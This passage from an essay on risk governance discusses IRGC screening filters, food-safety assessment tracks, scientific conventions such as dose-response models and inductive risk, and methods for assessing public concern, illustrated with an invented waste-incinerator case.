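| Bioaccumulation | Preference for fat over water (logarithmic scale) | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| Bioaccumulation | Half-life | 9 days | 243 days |

The Pandora filter sorts chemicals by their half-life and how far they typically travel. A chemical is red, and regulators should normally stop it, if one of these properties is high and the other is at least medium. It is yellow, and needs further consideration, if both are medium or if one is high and the other low. All other combinations are green. For example, a chemical with a half-life of 60 days would be red if it typically travels 1,000 km, but yellow if it travels only 200 km.

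Renn and colleagues applied the filters to 35 chemicals that American industry produces in large volumes, which they assumed posed no global threat, and to 44 covered by the Montreal, Kyoto and Stockholm agreements. None of the 35 was red on either filter. Thirty were green on both, and the other five were yellow on at least one. All 44 regulated chemicals were red on at least one. The filters separated the two groups completely, but the researchers had used the same chemicals to set the limits. They showed that a simple rule can reproduce the results of decades of negotiation about known substances, which is useful, but they did not show how often the rule would be wrong about a new one.

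The test also does not cover the questions about uncertainty and ambiguity. Whether a threat is politically ambiguous cannot be measured the way a half-life can in a laboratory, and Renn and colleagues set no numerical limits for it.

### The food-safety scheme

Marion Dreyer, Renn, Andy Stirling, Adrian Ely and colleagues adapted this approach to food in SAFE FOODS, a research project funded by the European Union. Their scheme has four tracks:

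| What the screen finds | Track |
|---|---|
| A threat that is certainly serious | Prevention |
| Scientific uncertainty | Precautionary assessment |
| Social and political ambiguity | Concern assessment |
| None of these | Conventional risk assessment |

The researchers expected conventional assessment to be enough for most food threats. Ely limits it to cases with enough data to estimate probabilities and harms confidently and no social or political concerns. One threat can need more than one kind of assessment.

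The amount of data available can change a threat's assessment route. Ely and Stirling (2009), in *The Process of Assessment*, compare pesticides with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by moulds. Another team in the project had adequate data on people's exposure to pesticides, but poor data on mycotoxins and on natural toxins in food. When assessors have to use assumptions in place of data, the uncertainty criteria may require a precautionary assessment as well, even if the toxin is neither new nor especially dangerous.

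The scheme calls for a concern assessment when people dispute the values at stake or the significance of the consequences. The 2004 model lists signs to look for: a perceived potential for catastrophe, institutional conflict or political mobilisation, an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and news coverage that amplifies the issue. Genetically modified crops are again a clear example. Ely notes that Europeans worried about who would control the technology, benefit from it and bear its risks, as well as about safety.

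The food scheme requires a concern assessment only when screening finds a reason for one, whereas the IRGC treats it as a normal half of risk appraisal. The food scheme's approach is cheaper, and an agency seems to have little reason to commission social research on every routine enzyme. But it makes accurate screening much more important, since a threat wrongly classed as undisputed may get no social research.

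In *The SAFE FOODS framework for improved risk analysis of foods*, Frewer describes a formal framing stage in which interested parties, experts and officials reach an initial shared understanding of the issue. This stage produces the assessors' terms of reference, which specify the appropriate forms of assessment. The assessors then start by applying the screening criteria, which others have helped to develop. In Europe, the assessors would mostly be staff of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

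### Judging a dispute before anyone has studied it

The scheme is awkwardly circular, because assessors must judge that a dispute exists before they order a concern assessment, whose purpose is to find out what people dispute and why.

Protest, institutional conflict and news coverage can be signs of ambiguity, but they are evidence of social mobilisation potential, which is how likely a risk is to provoke opposition, protest or political pressure. Ambiguity can exist without any of these signs. For example, consumers who have never heard of a new food process cannot protest against it. A screen that relies on visible conflict will tend to find disputes that are already under way but miss those that a decision is about to start.

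The usual reply is that the first sorting is provisional. In the 2004 model, regulators who find uncertainty, complexity or ambiguity during an appraisal can reassign the threat to a more suitable route. Assessors therefore do not need to understand a dispute at the start, as long as they can make a rough guess and are willing to change it.

EFSA, which receives hundreds of requests for scientific advice a year, provides an example of screening. *Societal insights in risk communication planning* (2023) describes how its staff sorted these requests from 2019 to 2021 using the first two stages of the IRGC framework. About once a month, a senior scientist, a social scientist and a communications specialist reviewed the new requests and picked out the potentially sensitive ones, usually by consensus. A wider group then checked those against 20 criteria covering the nature of the topic, public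 knowledge and perceptions, and the interest of institutions and stakeholders.

A decision tree turned the answers into a recommendation. Either a possible significant concern for public health or a risk to a vulnerable group was enough to require proactive communication. Most other features counted only if there was also at least one trigger under public perceptions and one under institutional interest. Highly sensitive topics could go on to a concern assessment. Staff could revisit the result as the scientific work progressed, and assessors and communicators talked regularly to catch requests that the first sorting had missed.

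The EFSA system supports the reply only in part, because it was designed to plan communication, not to choose how to assess a risk. Its designers also admit that the first sorting depends heavily on the experience and skill of the people doing it. Three experienced officials will probably recognise a controversy about pesticides because they have seen several, but their experience is less useful for a kind of dispute that is new to food regulators.

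Assessors can easily correct a provisional classification if they have mistaken a quiet topic for a disputed one, because the concern assessment will find little dispute. But if they classify a disputed topic as quiet, they collect no evidence of the dispute and may learn of it only after the decision. It therefore seems sensible to give doubtful cases at least a brief study. This can be quick, since EFSA's short opinion polls take about ten days, though even a poll can miss concerns that people form only after they learn more about a product.

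### The 2015 guidelines on emerging risks

Renn's account of early warning says little about who should do the work or what should happen to a warning afterwards. IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) address both, though as a road map for organisations to adapt and not as a theory. They define emerging risks as new risks, or familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions. The search therefore covers old hazards in changed settings as well as new ones. IRGC gives three sources of such risks:

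- Little is known about the effects of something new, such as a product of nanotechnology or synthetic biology.
- Growing connections within a complex system, such as an energy or communications network, produce surprises.
- The context of an established technology changes, for example because infrastructure ages or its operators become complacent.

The process has five steps. An organisation first looks for signals in the present and explores possible futures, then develops scenarios, chooses a strategy, carries it out and reviews the results. The signals are often weak, meaning early and hard to interpret, and IRGC thinks conventional estimates of likelihood can mislead at this stage. It gives the example of a chain of five uncertain developments. Even if the most likely outcome at each point has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all five occur is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The most likely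 future will therefore probably not happen, which is a good reason to prepare for several.

IRGC recommends appointing an emerging risk "conductor" to coordinate the people inside and outside the organisation who assess, manage and communicate about these risks. This addresses Renn's complaint about poor communication between those who watch for risks and those who act on them. IRGC also insists on involving top management, and its example of Kodak suggests why a conductor might not be enough. Kodak's engineers had developed digital photography as early as the 1970s, and people inside the company raised alerts, but its managers were comfortable with the profits from film and moved too late. The company went bankrupt in 2012. Those in charge of North Sea herring in the 1970s also failed to act on the signs they had.

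The guidelines also take the organisation's point of view. IRGC writes that what matters most to an organisation is its own potential exposure. That focus suits an insurer or a company like Kodak, whose main worry is its own survival, but it suits a public regulator less well. A company that looks only for threats to itself could also overlook harm to others that is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit or damage its reputation. The guidelines list protecting the public interest among their aims, but an organisation would have to add it to its own criteria for what to watch.

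Once a risk is on the watch list, the organisation has six options, which it can combine. It can act on the factors that make the risk emerge or grow, take precautions, reduce its own vulnerability, change how much risk it is willing to accept, use conventional methods if the risk is familiar, or do nothing. Doing nothing is reasonable when most alarms are false, provided somebody keeps monitoring the risk.

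IRGC also describes how a risk leaves the list. It may become familiar enough for routine management, the organisation may judge it tolerable, or it may disappear, with or without intervention. The white paper has no equivalent procedure, and any organisation that takes early warning seriously will need one. In the invented example, the organisation would eventually have to remove the 99 false alarms from its list of 108 without removing the nine real ones.

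## Scientific conventions: the assumptions fixed before measurement

Once screening has given a risk its route, the assessors still need rules for measuring it. A laboratory can't count harmful effects until someone has decided which effects are harmful, and nobody can estimate the danger of a small dose from tests at large ones without assuming something about the doses in between. Choosing these rules is the last component of pre-assessment. In the white paper, Renn describes them as informed but subjective judgements, which come either from consensus among experts or from joint decisions by assessors and managers. The selection rule is one of them. The others answer these questions:

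- Which effects count as adverse?
- How should assessors combine different effects, such as early deaths, late deaths and chronic illness, on one scale?
- Which tests give valid evidence that one thing causes another?
- How do assessors get from effects at high doses to effects at low ones?
- Who takes in the substance, and how much?
- How should an assessment treat harm that falls unevenly on different people, regions or generations?
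- Which methods of studying people's concerns are reliable?

Because of the last question, social researchers must also justify their survey and interview methods before they see any answers. Likewise, anyone testing an AI system must decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

### What counts as an adverse effect

Renn's example of a judgement about harm is the no-adverse-effect level, which toxicologists usually call the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). It is the highest dose in a study at which researchers find no statistically or biologically significant increase in harmful effects over an untreated control group. Regulators often divide it by 100 to set an acceptable intake for people, allowing a factor of ten for differences between animals and humans and another ten for differences among humans.

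The no-adverse-effect level depends on what researchers regard as harm. Some chemicals make rats' livers grow larger without any visible damage, and the livers shrink again when the dosing stops. Suppose a study uses daily doses of 1, 10 and 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the livers grow at 10 and show damage at 100. From the same measurements, toxicologists would set the level at 10 if they treat the growth as a harmless adaptation, or at 1 if they treat it as harm, which would reduce the acceptable human intake tenfold.

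The result also depends on what the study can detect. The philosopher Heather Douglas points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that toxicologists define an observable effect by statistical significance, and that most animal studies use 50 to 100 animals at each dose. If a dose gives cancer to an extra 1% of animals, there is about a 60% chance that a group of 50 will contain no extra cases (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). In a population of 10 million, the same 1% would mean 100,000 extra cases. Even if none of the 50 animals developed a tumour, the true rate could be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

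For a given study, researchers can reduce false negatives only by accepting more false positives. If they relax the standard for significance, they miss fewer real effects but more often blame the chemical for tumours that arose by chance. A stricter standard does the reverse. Doses in animal studies are usually a factor of ten apart, so one false negative can make the "safe" dose at least ten times too high. Larger groups of animals would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats.

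### From high doses to low ones

Suppose a study finds that 100 units of a substance cause an excess cancer risk of 1 in 100, and 10 million people each take in 1 unit. To estimate the number of resulting cancer cases, assessors need a dose-response model, a rule for how risk changes with dose.

In a linear model, a hundredth of the dose carries a hundredth of the risk, or 1 in 10,000, which gives 1,000 cases. In a quadratic model, the risk is proportional to the square of the dose, so it falls by a factor of 10,000 to 1 in a million, which gives 10 cases. If the substance has no effect below a threshold of 5 units, there are no cases.

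| Model | Excess risk at 1 unit | Cases among 10 million people | Dose with a risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 units |
| Quadratic | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 1 unit |
| Threshold at 5 units | None | None | About 5 units |

All three models fit the one measurement exactly. If removing the substance would cost £100 million, each prevented case costs £100,000 under the linear model and £10 million under the quadratic one. Under the threshold model, removing the substance prevents no cases. The last column matters because Douglas reports that American agencies set the acceptable lifetime cancer risk at 1 in a million. A regulator who applied that limit would allow about 500 times as much of the substance under the threshold model as under the linear one.

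More testing would not easily show which model is right. At 50 units, the linear model predicts an excess risk of 0.5% and the quadratic model 0.25%. In a group of 50 animals, that is an expected difference of an eighth of a tumour. Assessors therefore have to rely on what they know about how the substance works.

The biological evidence doesn't settle whether dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, has a threshold, meaning a dose below which it is harmless. Toxicologists traditionally assume that every poison has one. But radiation has no threshold, because a single particle can damage a cell in a way that leads to cancer, and American regulators assume the same of chemicals that damage DNA. Douglas treats dioxin as a substance that does not damage DNA but helps cancers to grow once the damage exists, and it isn't clear which assumption suits such a substance. In one important rat study,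 nearly all the livers with tumours at the two higher doses also showed signs of poisoning. If the poisoning caused the tumours, there is probably a threshold. However, dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs, which suggests that the liver damage may not be the cause. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

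### Who takes in the dose

In the invented example, everyone took in the same dose. Suppose instead that 1 unit is an average, and that 100,000 people who eat a lot of fish from a polluted river take in 10 units each while the other 9.9 million take in about 0.9.

Under the linear model, the number of cases stays at 1,000, because only the total dose matters. Under the quadratic model, it rises from 10 to about 18. Under the threshold model, it rises from none to about 53, if the risk rises linearly from zero at 5 units to 1 in 100 at 100 units. An agency that combined the threshold model with average exposure would report no harm, though each assumption might look reasonable by itself.

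All 53 cases would be among the people who eat the most fish. Even under the linear model, these people are 1% of the population but have 10% of the cases. This doesn't show in a national total, so assessors have to decide in advance whether to report results for separate groups. Renn's list also covers differences between generations, which arise when a substance persists and the people who benefit from it aren't those who fall ill.

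### Adding up different harms

Assessors who want to compare hazards need an aggregation rule, a way to combine different effects into one figure. Suppose one hazard kills ten people who each lose 10 years of life, and another kills four people who each lose 60. The first is worse if assessors count deaths, but the second is worse if they count years of life lost (240 against 100).

Counting deaths treats every death as equally bad, while counting years of life lost gives more weight to the deaths of young people. Some people think this is right because the young lose more, and others think it is unfair to the old. An agency could compromise by adding a fixed number of years to the total for each death. The two hazards then rank equally if that number is about 23, and the first ranks worse if it is higher. The agency could not determine the right number from medical studies. If the hazards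 also cause illness, the agency needs another rule for comparing harms such as a decade of chronic pain and an early death.

### The argument from inductive risk

The aggregation rule plainly involves values. Choosing a significance level or a dose-response model looks more like ordinary science, and many scientists and philosophers have held that moral and political values should play no part in it, a view known as the value-free ideal. The best-known objection is the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

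The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a short, influential version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

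Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *A* the loss from wrongly accepting it and *R* the loss from wrongly rejecting it. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting has an expected loss of *p* × *R*. Accepting is therefore better only if *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *R*). If wrongly calling the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, the scientist should be more than 99.9% sure that it is safe before accepting that hypothesis. If shipping bad buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, being more than 80% sure that they are good is enough.

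Rudner distinguished this from the weaker claim that values influence which topics scientists study. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept the weaker claim, because choosing a topic comes before the research, whereas accepting a hypothesis is part of it.

Douglas extends the argument to earlier stages, where scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example of classification is the rat study of dioxin, which Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and on which regulators relied heavily. Pathologists have read the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, with different results:

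| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | Rats with liver tumours, Dow Chemical (1978) | Reviewer for the US Environmental Protection Agency (1980) | Panel for the paper industry (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

In all three readings, tumours increased significantly at 10 and 100 nanograms but not at 1, so all three would give the same no-adverse-effect level for liver tumours. A linear model is more sensitive to differences between the readings. At 10 nanograms, the excess over the control group was about 35 percentage points in the 1980 reading but 16 in the 1990 one. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

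Pathologists had adopted a new system for classifying liver changes between the readings, so the counts don't establish that each reading suited whoever paid for it. Even with the new system, the seven members of the 1990 panel disagreed and settled cases by majority vote. Some growths were borderline, and a pathologist who calls all of these harmless will probably make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all tumours will probably make it look more dangerous. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences should take them into account.

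Douglas generally supports hiding from the pathologists which rats received which dose, so that their errors fall evenly on all the groups. This could not fully work here because livers at the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, which could reveal the dose. Most of the borderline growths were in those same livers.

In her view, values affect only how much evidence is enough and cannot replace it. Wanting dioxin to be safe, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. Values need not be considered at all when there is almost no chance of error or when an error would have no practical effects.

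### Can scientists just report the uncertainty?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but should assign probabilities to them and leave the decision to others. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both. If the scientist always used the doctor's standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

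Rudner anticipated this reply. He says that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he calls Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view. He also admits that his view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and that it does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

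Later defenders of value-free science don't rely on scientists giving a precise probability. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, suggests that scientists can report a range, use several models or state a result as conditional on an assumption. In the dose example, they could say that the exposure causes between 0 and 1,000 cases, depending on the model. He gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a real-world example, since it has guidelines for expressing uncertainty in its reports. His motive is democratic, as he thinks that experts who build their own values into their findings take decisions about collective goals away from legitimate institutions.

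In a response Betz quotes, Douglas argues, much as Rudner does, that someone still has to judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough and what would follow if it weren't. Betz thinks scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, at which point doubting it is like doubting that the external world exists.

This is probably true, but a more cautious claim is less informative as well as less likely to be wrong. In *Comment*, a reply to Brian MacGillivray's defence of value-free risk assessment, Hicks, Wright and Magnus (2020) concede that his criticisms succeed against some versions of the argument, but they maintain that inquiry unavoidably involves such trade-offs. A range of 0 to 1,000 cases is little help to an official deciding whether to spend £100 million. Adding a model in which small doses are more dangerous than the linear model implies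 would widen the range further, and somebody has to decide whether that model is plausible enough to include.

Advisers also cannot always choose how they express their uncertainty. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalising his assumption about how they must report. The IPCC's guidelines, for instance, reserve the word "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. An adviser whose estimate runs from 60% to 70% has to decide whether to use the word, and can reasonably consider whether wrongly using it or wrongly withholding it would do more damage.

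Jeffrey and Betz seem right about the final stage of an assessment. Running three dose-response models instead of one takes little extra work, and the official can then weigh the errors. Their approach is harder to apply to the rat livers. A report could include all three sets of counts, but each count already depends on many small judgements about borderline growths, and no official could review them all.

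### Risk assessment policy

Much of this dispute is about who should weigh the consequences of error. The Codex Alimentarius Commission offers a practical answer in its risk assessment policy, a set of documented guidelines for the choices and judgements that assessors will have to make. The Commission and its subsidiary bodies are responsible for advice on managing risks, while joint expert bodies of the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization do most of the assessing. Under the Commission's principles, risk managers set the policy before the assessment starts, in consultation with the assessors and other interested parties.

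A policy might require assessors to assume that any carcinogen that damages DNA has no safe dose, and to estimate exposure from the diet of heavy consumers instead of the average diet. The assessors then don't have to decide how to balance public health against the cost of regulation. This partly addresses Betz's democratic concern without treating the choices as purely scientific. It also partly addresses Douglas's complaint that scientists take risks of error that public decision-makers never hear about.

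But a policy can cover only the choices people foresee. Douglas notes that difficulties in classifying data often appear after researchers have chosen their methods, as they did with the liver slides. Managers might also pick whichever assumption makes a product they favour look safe. This is harder if they have to write the policy before anyone knows the results, though they may have a good idea of what result each assumption will produce.

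### Disclosing the conventions

According to Renn, the IRGC holds that assessors cannot avoid conventions and that using them does not discredit the results. He adds that managers and interested parties must know the conventions and understand the reasons for them. They can then interpret an assessment more cautiously and see under what conditions its results hold.

This position is sensible as long as assessors had good reasons for their conventions apart from the results. An estimate of 1,000 cases is a legitimate finding if there are biological grounds for the linear model. It would be worth much less if the agency had tried all three models and kept the one that supported a ban it already wanted.

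How an agency discloses its conventions also matters. The note "linear model assumed" is accurate, but few readers could tell from it that a quadratic model would have given 10 cases instead of 1,000. Printing both figures, with the reason for preferring one, would be more useful.

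## Concern assessment: how public concerns are studied

Concern assessment is meant to find out, for example, whether the neighbours of a chemical plant care more about a possible leak, the smell or the owner's past record, and what they would do if nobody listened to them. A regulator can't learn this from an engineer's estimate of how many people a leak would probably injure.

### The order of work

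In the white paper, Renn describes risk appraisal as having two stages. First, natural and technical scientists make their best estimate of the physical harm. Social scientists and economists then identify the issues that individuals or society as a whole link with the risk. They also estimate the secondary effects of people's responses to the risk, such as legal liability, lost trust and political mobilisation, which may be much larger than the physical harm. For instance, if a company sells contaminated yoghurt that makes 20 people mildly ill, most of the cost may come from customers who stop buying any yoghurt for several months.

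There is a practical reason for this order. To estimate the yoghurt company's liability, an economist needs to know how many people the product is likely to harm and how likely they are to sue. But by the time the social researchers start, the scientists have already decided what to measure, and if people turn out to be most worried about something else, the scientists have more work to do. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), guidance for British officials, also puts the expert assessment before the assessment of public concern, but the Treasury accepts that officials may need to repeat steps or take them out of order.

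The social researchers' findings are about people, so it can be true that 60% of residents believe a plant will give them cancer even if the plant is harmless. IRGC's 2017 diagram divides concern assessment into risk perceptions, social concerns and socio-economic impacts. A resident who overestimates how many accidents lorries cause has a mistaken perception of the risk. Her wish for a quiet street is a concern, which accident statistics could not prove wrong.

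### What each method can show

Surveys are the best way to find out how many people hold a view and how groups differ. The UK government's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) had 11,727 online respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of at most about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the respondents came from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, so they may differ from other people in ways that a larger sample would not correct.

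Respondents may also understand the same question differently. The Treasury guidance includes an example from an American health survey, which asked how likely a person was to catch the AIDS virus by sharing plates, forks or glasses with someone who had AIDS. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff put the question to a fairly uniform group and then asked what they thought it meant. Most (82%) thought of sharing during a single meal, but 39% assumed the sharing happened once, 20% several times and 28% routinely, while 12% were unsure. Two people with identical beliefs about infection could therefore have given different answers.

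Researchers can find some of these problems before a survey starts. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025* (2025) describes how the previous year's British survey was tested. Test respondents filled in the questionnaire while describing their experience of it to a researcher. The team amended the questions, tried them on 813 people and saw no need for further changes. This kind of testing can expose confusing questions, but it is less likely to reveal that an important one is missing.

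Interviews and focus groups can show how people reason about a topic. The Treasury suggests starting with very open questions about what people know, so that the interviewer doesn't impose a frame. The interviewer then prompts them to think about exposure, effects and ways to reduce the harm, and asks for more and more detail. People may also be asked to sort random photographs by their relevance to the topic and explain their choices, which can reveal associations that experts would not expect. These methods don't show how common a view is. If five of the eight people in a focus group mention smell, it doesn't follow that 63% of the town would. One confident speaker may have put the idea into the others' heads.

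In a structured hearing, organised groups present their positions and answer questions. Researchers can learn what each group wants, what it knows about local conditions and where it is likely to clash with others. They can't learn how many people agree with each group, and a group that expects to negotiate later may overstate its demands. In a 2014 paper on urban planning, Renn and Andreas Klinke suggest hearings or a Group Delphi for assessing concerns. In a Group Delphi, small groups of experts make separate estimates, explain their differences to each other and estimate again. This can clarify why the experts disagree, but they may still misjudge public concern.

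Economists can estimate the monetary value of some concerns and secondary effects. For instance, they might ask people what they would pay for a safety feature that cut their annual risk of death from 8 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. If the average answer is £50, then 25,000 people would together pay £1.25 million to prevent one death a year among them. That is within the Treasury's benchmark range of £1 million to £1.5 million, in 2002 prices, for preventing an accidental death.

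The result depends on which question economists ask. The Treasury notes that people tend to demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to reduce it. Economists have to choose between asking residents what they would pay to keep a factory away, which implies that its owner has a right to build it, and asking what compensation they would accept, which implies that residents have a right to refuse. Neither answer shows whether residents think the arrangement is fair.

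IRGC also suggests social media as a source of information about public opinion and new phenomena. Posts are easy to collect, record what people say unprompted, and appear before anyone has commissioned a survey. But many people never post, some post constantly, and a sudden burst of messages may come from an organised campaign. IRGC lists the inappropriate use of social media analysis among the possible failures of risk assessment, and the same caution applies to studying concerns.

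### The Treasury's six factors

Renn's white paper lists six indicators of public concern from a consultation draft that the UK Treasury issued in 2004. The draft became official guidance in June 2005, as a supplement to the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising policies and spending. All six factors are in the final version, in an annex called the concern assessment tool. Officials or researchers give each factor a level from 1 to 5:

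| Factor | Level 1, least concern | Level 5, most concern |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity and experience | Most of society knows the hazard well | The risk is entirely new |
| Understanding | Detailed knowledge is widespread | Nobody understands the risk well |
| Equity and benefits | Harms and rewards are fairly shared | A few people gain at extreme cost to everyone else |
| Fear or dread | Effects are trivial and temporary | Effects are catastrophic, permanent and greatly feared |
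| Control | People choose the risk and fully control it | Others impose the risk and people have no control |
| Trust | People know and trust those who create and manage the risk | People trust neither |

The Treasury chose these factors because psychological research suggested that each is linked to greater concern. The tool includes questions for each factor. Under trust, for example, assessors ask whether the body managing the risk has a good record and whether the people creating the risk could gain by cutting costs. The Treasury wants these questions to guide a facilitator through interviews and workshops, and warns against just reading them out as a questionnaire. If a group can't agree on a level, the facilitator records the different positions.

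The Treasury doesn't add the six levels together, partly because the factors overlap. Distrusting a company may make people feel less in control, and a total would then count the same problem twice. A total would also hide where the concern comes from. Suppose one group scores 5 on trust and 1 on dread, another scores the reverse, and their other scores match. Their totals would be equal, but an independent inspector might satisfy only the first group.

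The levels look more exact than they are. On the equity scale, level 3 applies when the benefits are fairly shared and the harm isn't, and level 4 when neither is, but no level clearly fits a case where the harm is fairly shared and the benefits aren't. On the familiarity scale, an entirely new risk scores 5, but the Treasury notes that people may be less concerned about a risk if they are completely unaware of it. A 5 may therefore be a forecast of how people will react once they hear about the risk. The Treasury recommends asking people directly how concerned they are, both before and after going through the factors, which lets assessors check the scores.

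The Treasury allows an expert assessment of likely opinion in place of new research when time is short and the public's views on very similar risks are well known. It also allows experts in public behaviour to estimate concern when a decision is urgent. This is better than ignoring concern, but the result is a prediction and assessors should label it as one. More generally, the Treasury suggests that officials first ask experts about likely concerns and then focus the consultation on those. This saves time if the experts are right, but it seems riskier because officials may never ask about the concern that matters most if the experts are wrong.

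### The mobilisation criterion

Renn's other main instrument comes from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a scientific body that advises the federal government. In the late 1990s the council proposed a set of criteria for comparing risks. Most were physical, such as how long a harm lasts and how far it spreads, but one was mobilisation potential. Renn reports in the white paper that, after experts and risk managers had reviewed the proposal, this single criterion became four:

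- *Inequity:* an unfair distribution of risks and benefits over time, between places or between social groups.
- *Psychological stress:* the discomfort that people associate with the risk or its source.
- *Conflict potential:* the likely political or public pressure on the bodies that regulate the risk.
- *Spill-over:* effects in other fields, such as a fall in financial markets or a loss of confidence in institutions.

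Inequity and stress overlap with equity and dread in the Treasury's tool. Conflict potential and spill-over have no direct counterpart there, because the Treasury's factors are mainly about why people are worried, and these two are about the effects of that worry. This matters because concern and mobilisation don't always go together. People may be frightened of a risk but lack the organisation, money or time to oppose it, while a small group with a good lawyer can delay a project that most of its neighbours hardly think about. An assessor who used only the Treasury's tool could describe people's fears accurately but fail to anticipate a lawsuit.

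Spill-over is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, since it depends on events outside the field being studied. An assessor who asked consumers about beef in the 1980s could have recorded their fear of BSE, but would have found it much harder to predict how far the affair would damage confidence in later official advice about other foods.

### The questions of 2017

In its 2017 text, IRGC replaced scoring with six groups of questions:

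- What are the opinions, values and concerns of different stakeholders, and how involved or responsible are they?
- Do biases affect how people perceive the risk?
- What social, organisational or cultural constraints do people face?
- How do people respond to the risk, and could they mobilise?
- What part do institutions and the media play in defining concerns and dealing with them?
- Are risk managers likely to face conflict over perceptions, values or an unequal distribution of benefits and risks?

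The questions go beyond the Treasury's factors to include the behaviour of institutions. If a newspaper has campaigned against a factory for years, an assessor should know that before interpreting a survey of the newspaper's readers. The question about biases needs care, because an assessor who looks mainly for biases may wrongly treat people's objection to bearing a risk for someone else's profit as an error.

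IRGC names three common failures at this stage. Assessors may misunderstand the biases that affect perception, have little confidence in their data, models or interpretation, or pay too little attention to the concerns of different groups and what drives their behaviour. It is odd to call low confidence a failure, since it may honestly reflect the difficulty of a problem, such as predicting a protest two years ahead. Hiding low confidence would be a failure, as would accepting poor data when better data could reasonably be obtained.

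### An invented case: a waste incinerator

Suppose a company wants to build an incinerator for the whole county's household waste at the edge of a town with 40,000 adults. About 4,000 of them live near the site. Engineers estimate that the emissions would add a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in a million at the most exposed home. Even if all 4,000 people faced that risk, the expected number of extra cases would be 0.004. The engineers' assignment covers only emissions.

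Researchers begin with open interviews of 20 residents. Many talk about smoke. Several bring up an old landfill site that smelled for years, although the council had promised it would not. Three parents mention lorries passing the primary school, a subject not on the researchers' list.

The researchers add lorries to the questionnaire and send it to 2,000 randomly chosen adults, 1,000 near the site and 1,000 elsewhere. They receive 300 replies from each group.

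| Response | Near the site | Rest of the town | Whole town, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned overall | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Lorries are a main worry | 70% | 10% | 16% |
| Illness from smoke is a main worry | 50% | 30% | 32% |
| Do not trust the company to report a breach | 65% | 45% | 47% |
| Unfair for the town to take the county's waste | 80% | 50% | 53% |
| Would protest or sign a petition | 50% | 10% | 14% |

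People near the site are 10% of the adults but half of the respondents, so the researchers have to weight the answers. The share of the town that is very concerned is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%. Without weighting, they would have reported 40%. But the weighted figure makes lorries look like a minor issue, when they are the most common worry among people near the site. The researchers should report the results for each area separately.

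Each area's figures have a margin of error of up to about six percentage points, but non-response could cause a much larger error. Near the site, 180 of the 1,000 people in the sample said they were very concerned. The true share could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 700 people who didn't reply were very concerned, to 88%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but worried people are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about an incinerator, so the researchers telephone some of those who didn't reply to see how their views differ.

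The researchers also collect 1,400 social media posts about the plan, most of them hostile. Twelve accounts wrote 900 of the posts, so they don't use the total to measure opinion. The posts do show that anger about the landfill is common among the most active opponents.

The researchers then hold a hearing with the company, the council, a residents' association, local doctors and dairy farmers. The farmers explain that their buyer can suspend its contract if customers doubt the safety of the milk, even when tests find nothing wrong. An economist on the team calculates that a three-month suspension would cost the 12 farms about £50,000 each, or £600,000 in total. Nobody at the hearing can say how likely a suspension is.

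The researchers combine all this in a written concern profile:

| Concern or effect | Who is affected | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries near the school | Mainly people near the site | Interviews and survey | The engineers did not study accidents |
| Illness from smoke | People across the town | Interviews and survey | People may not have seen the engineers' estimate |
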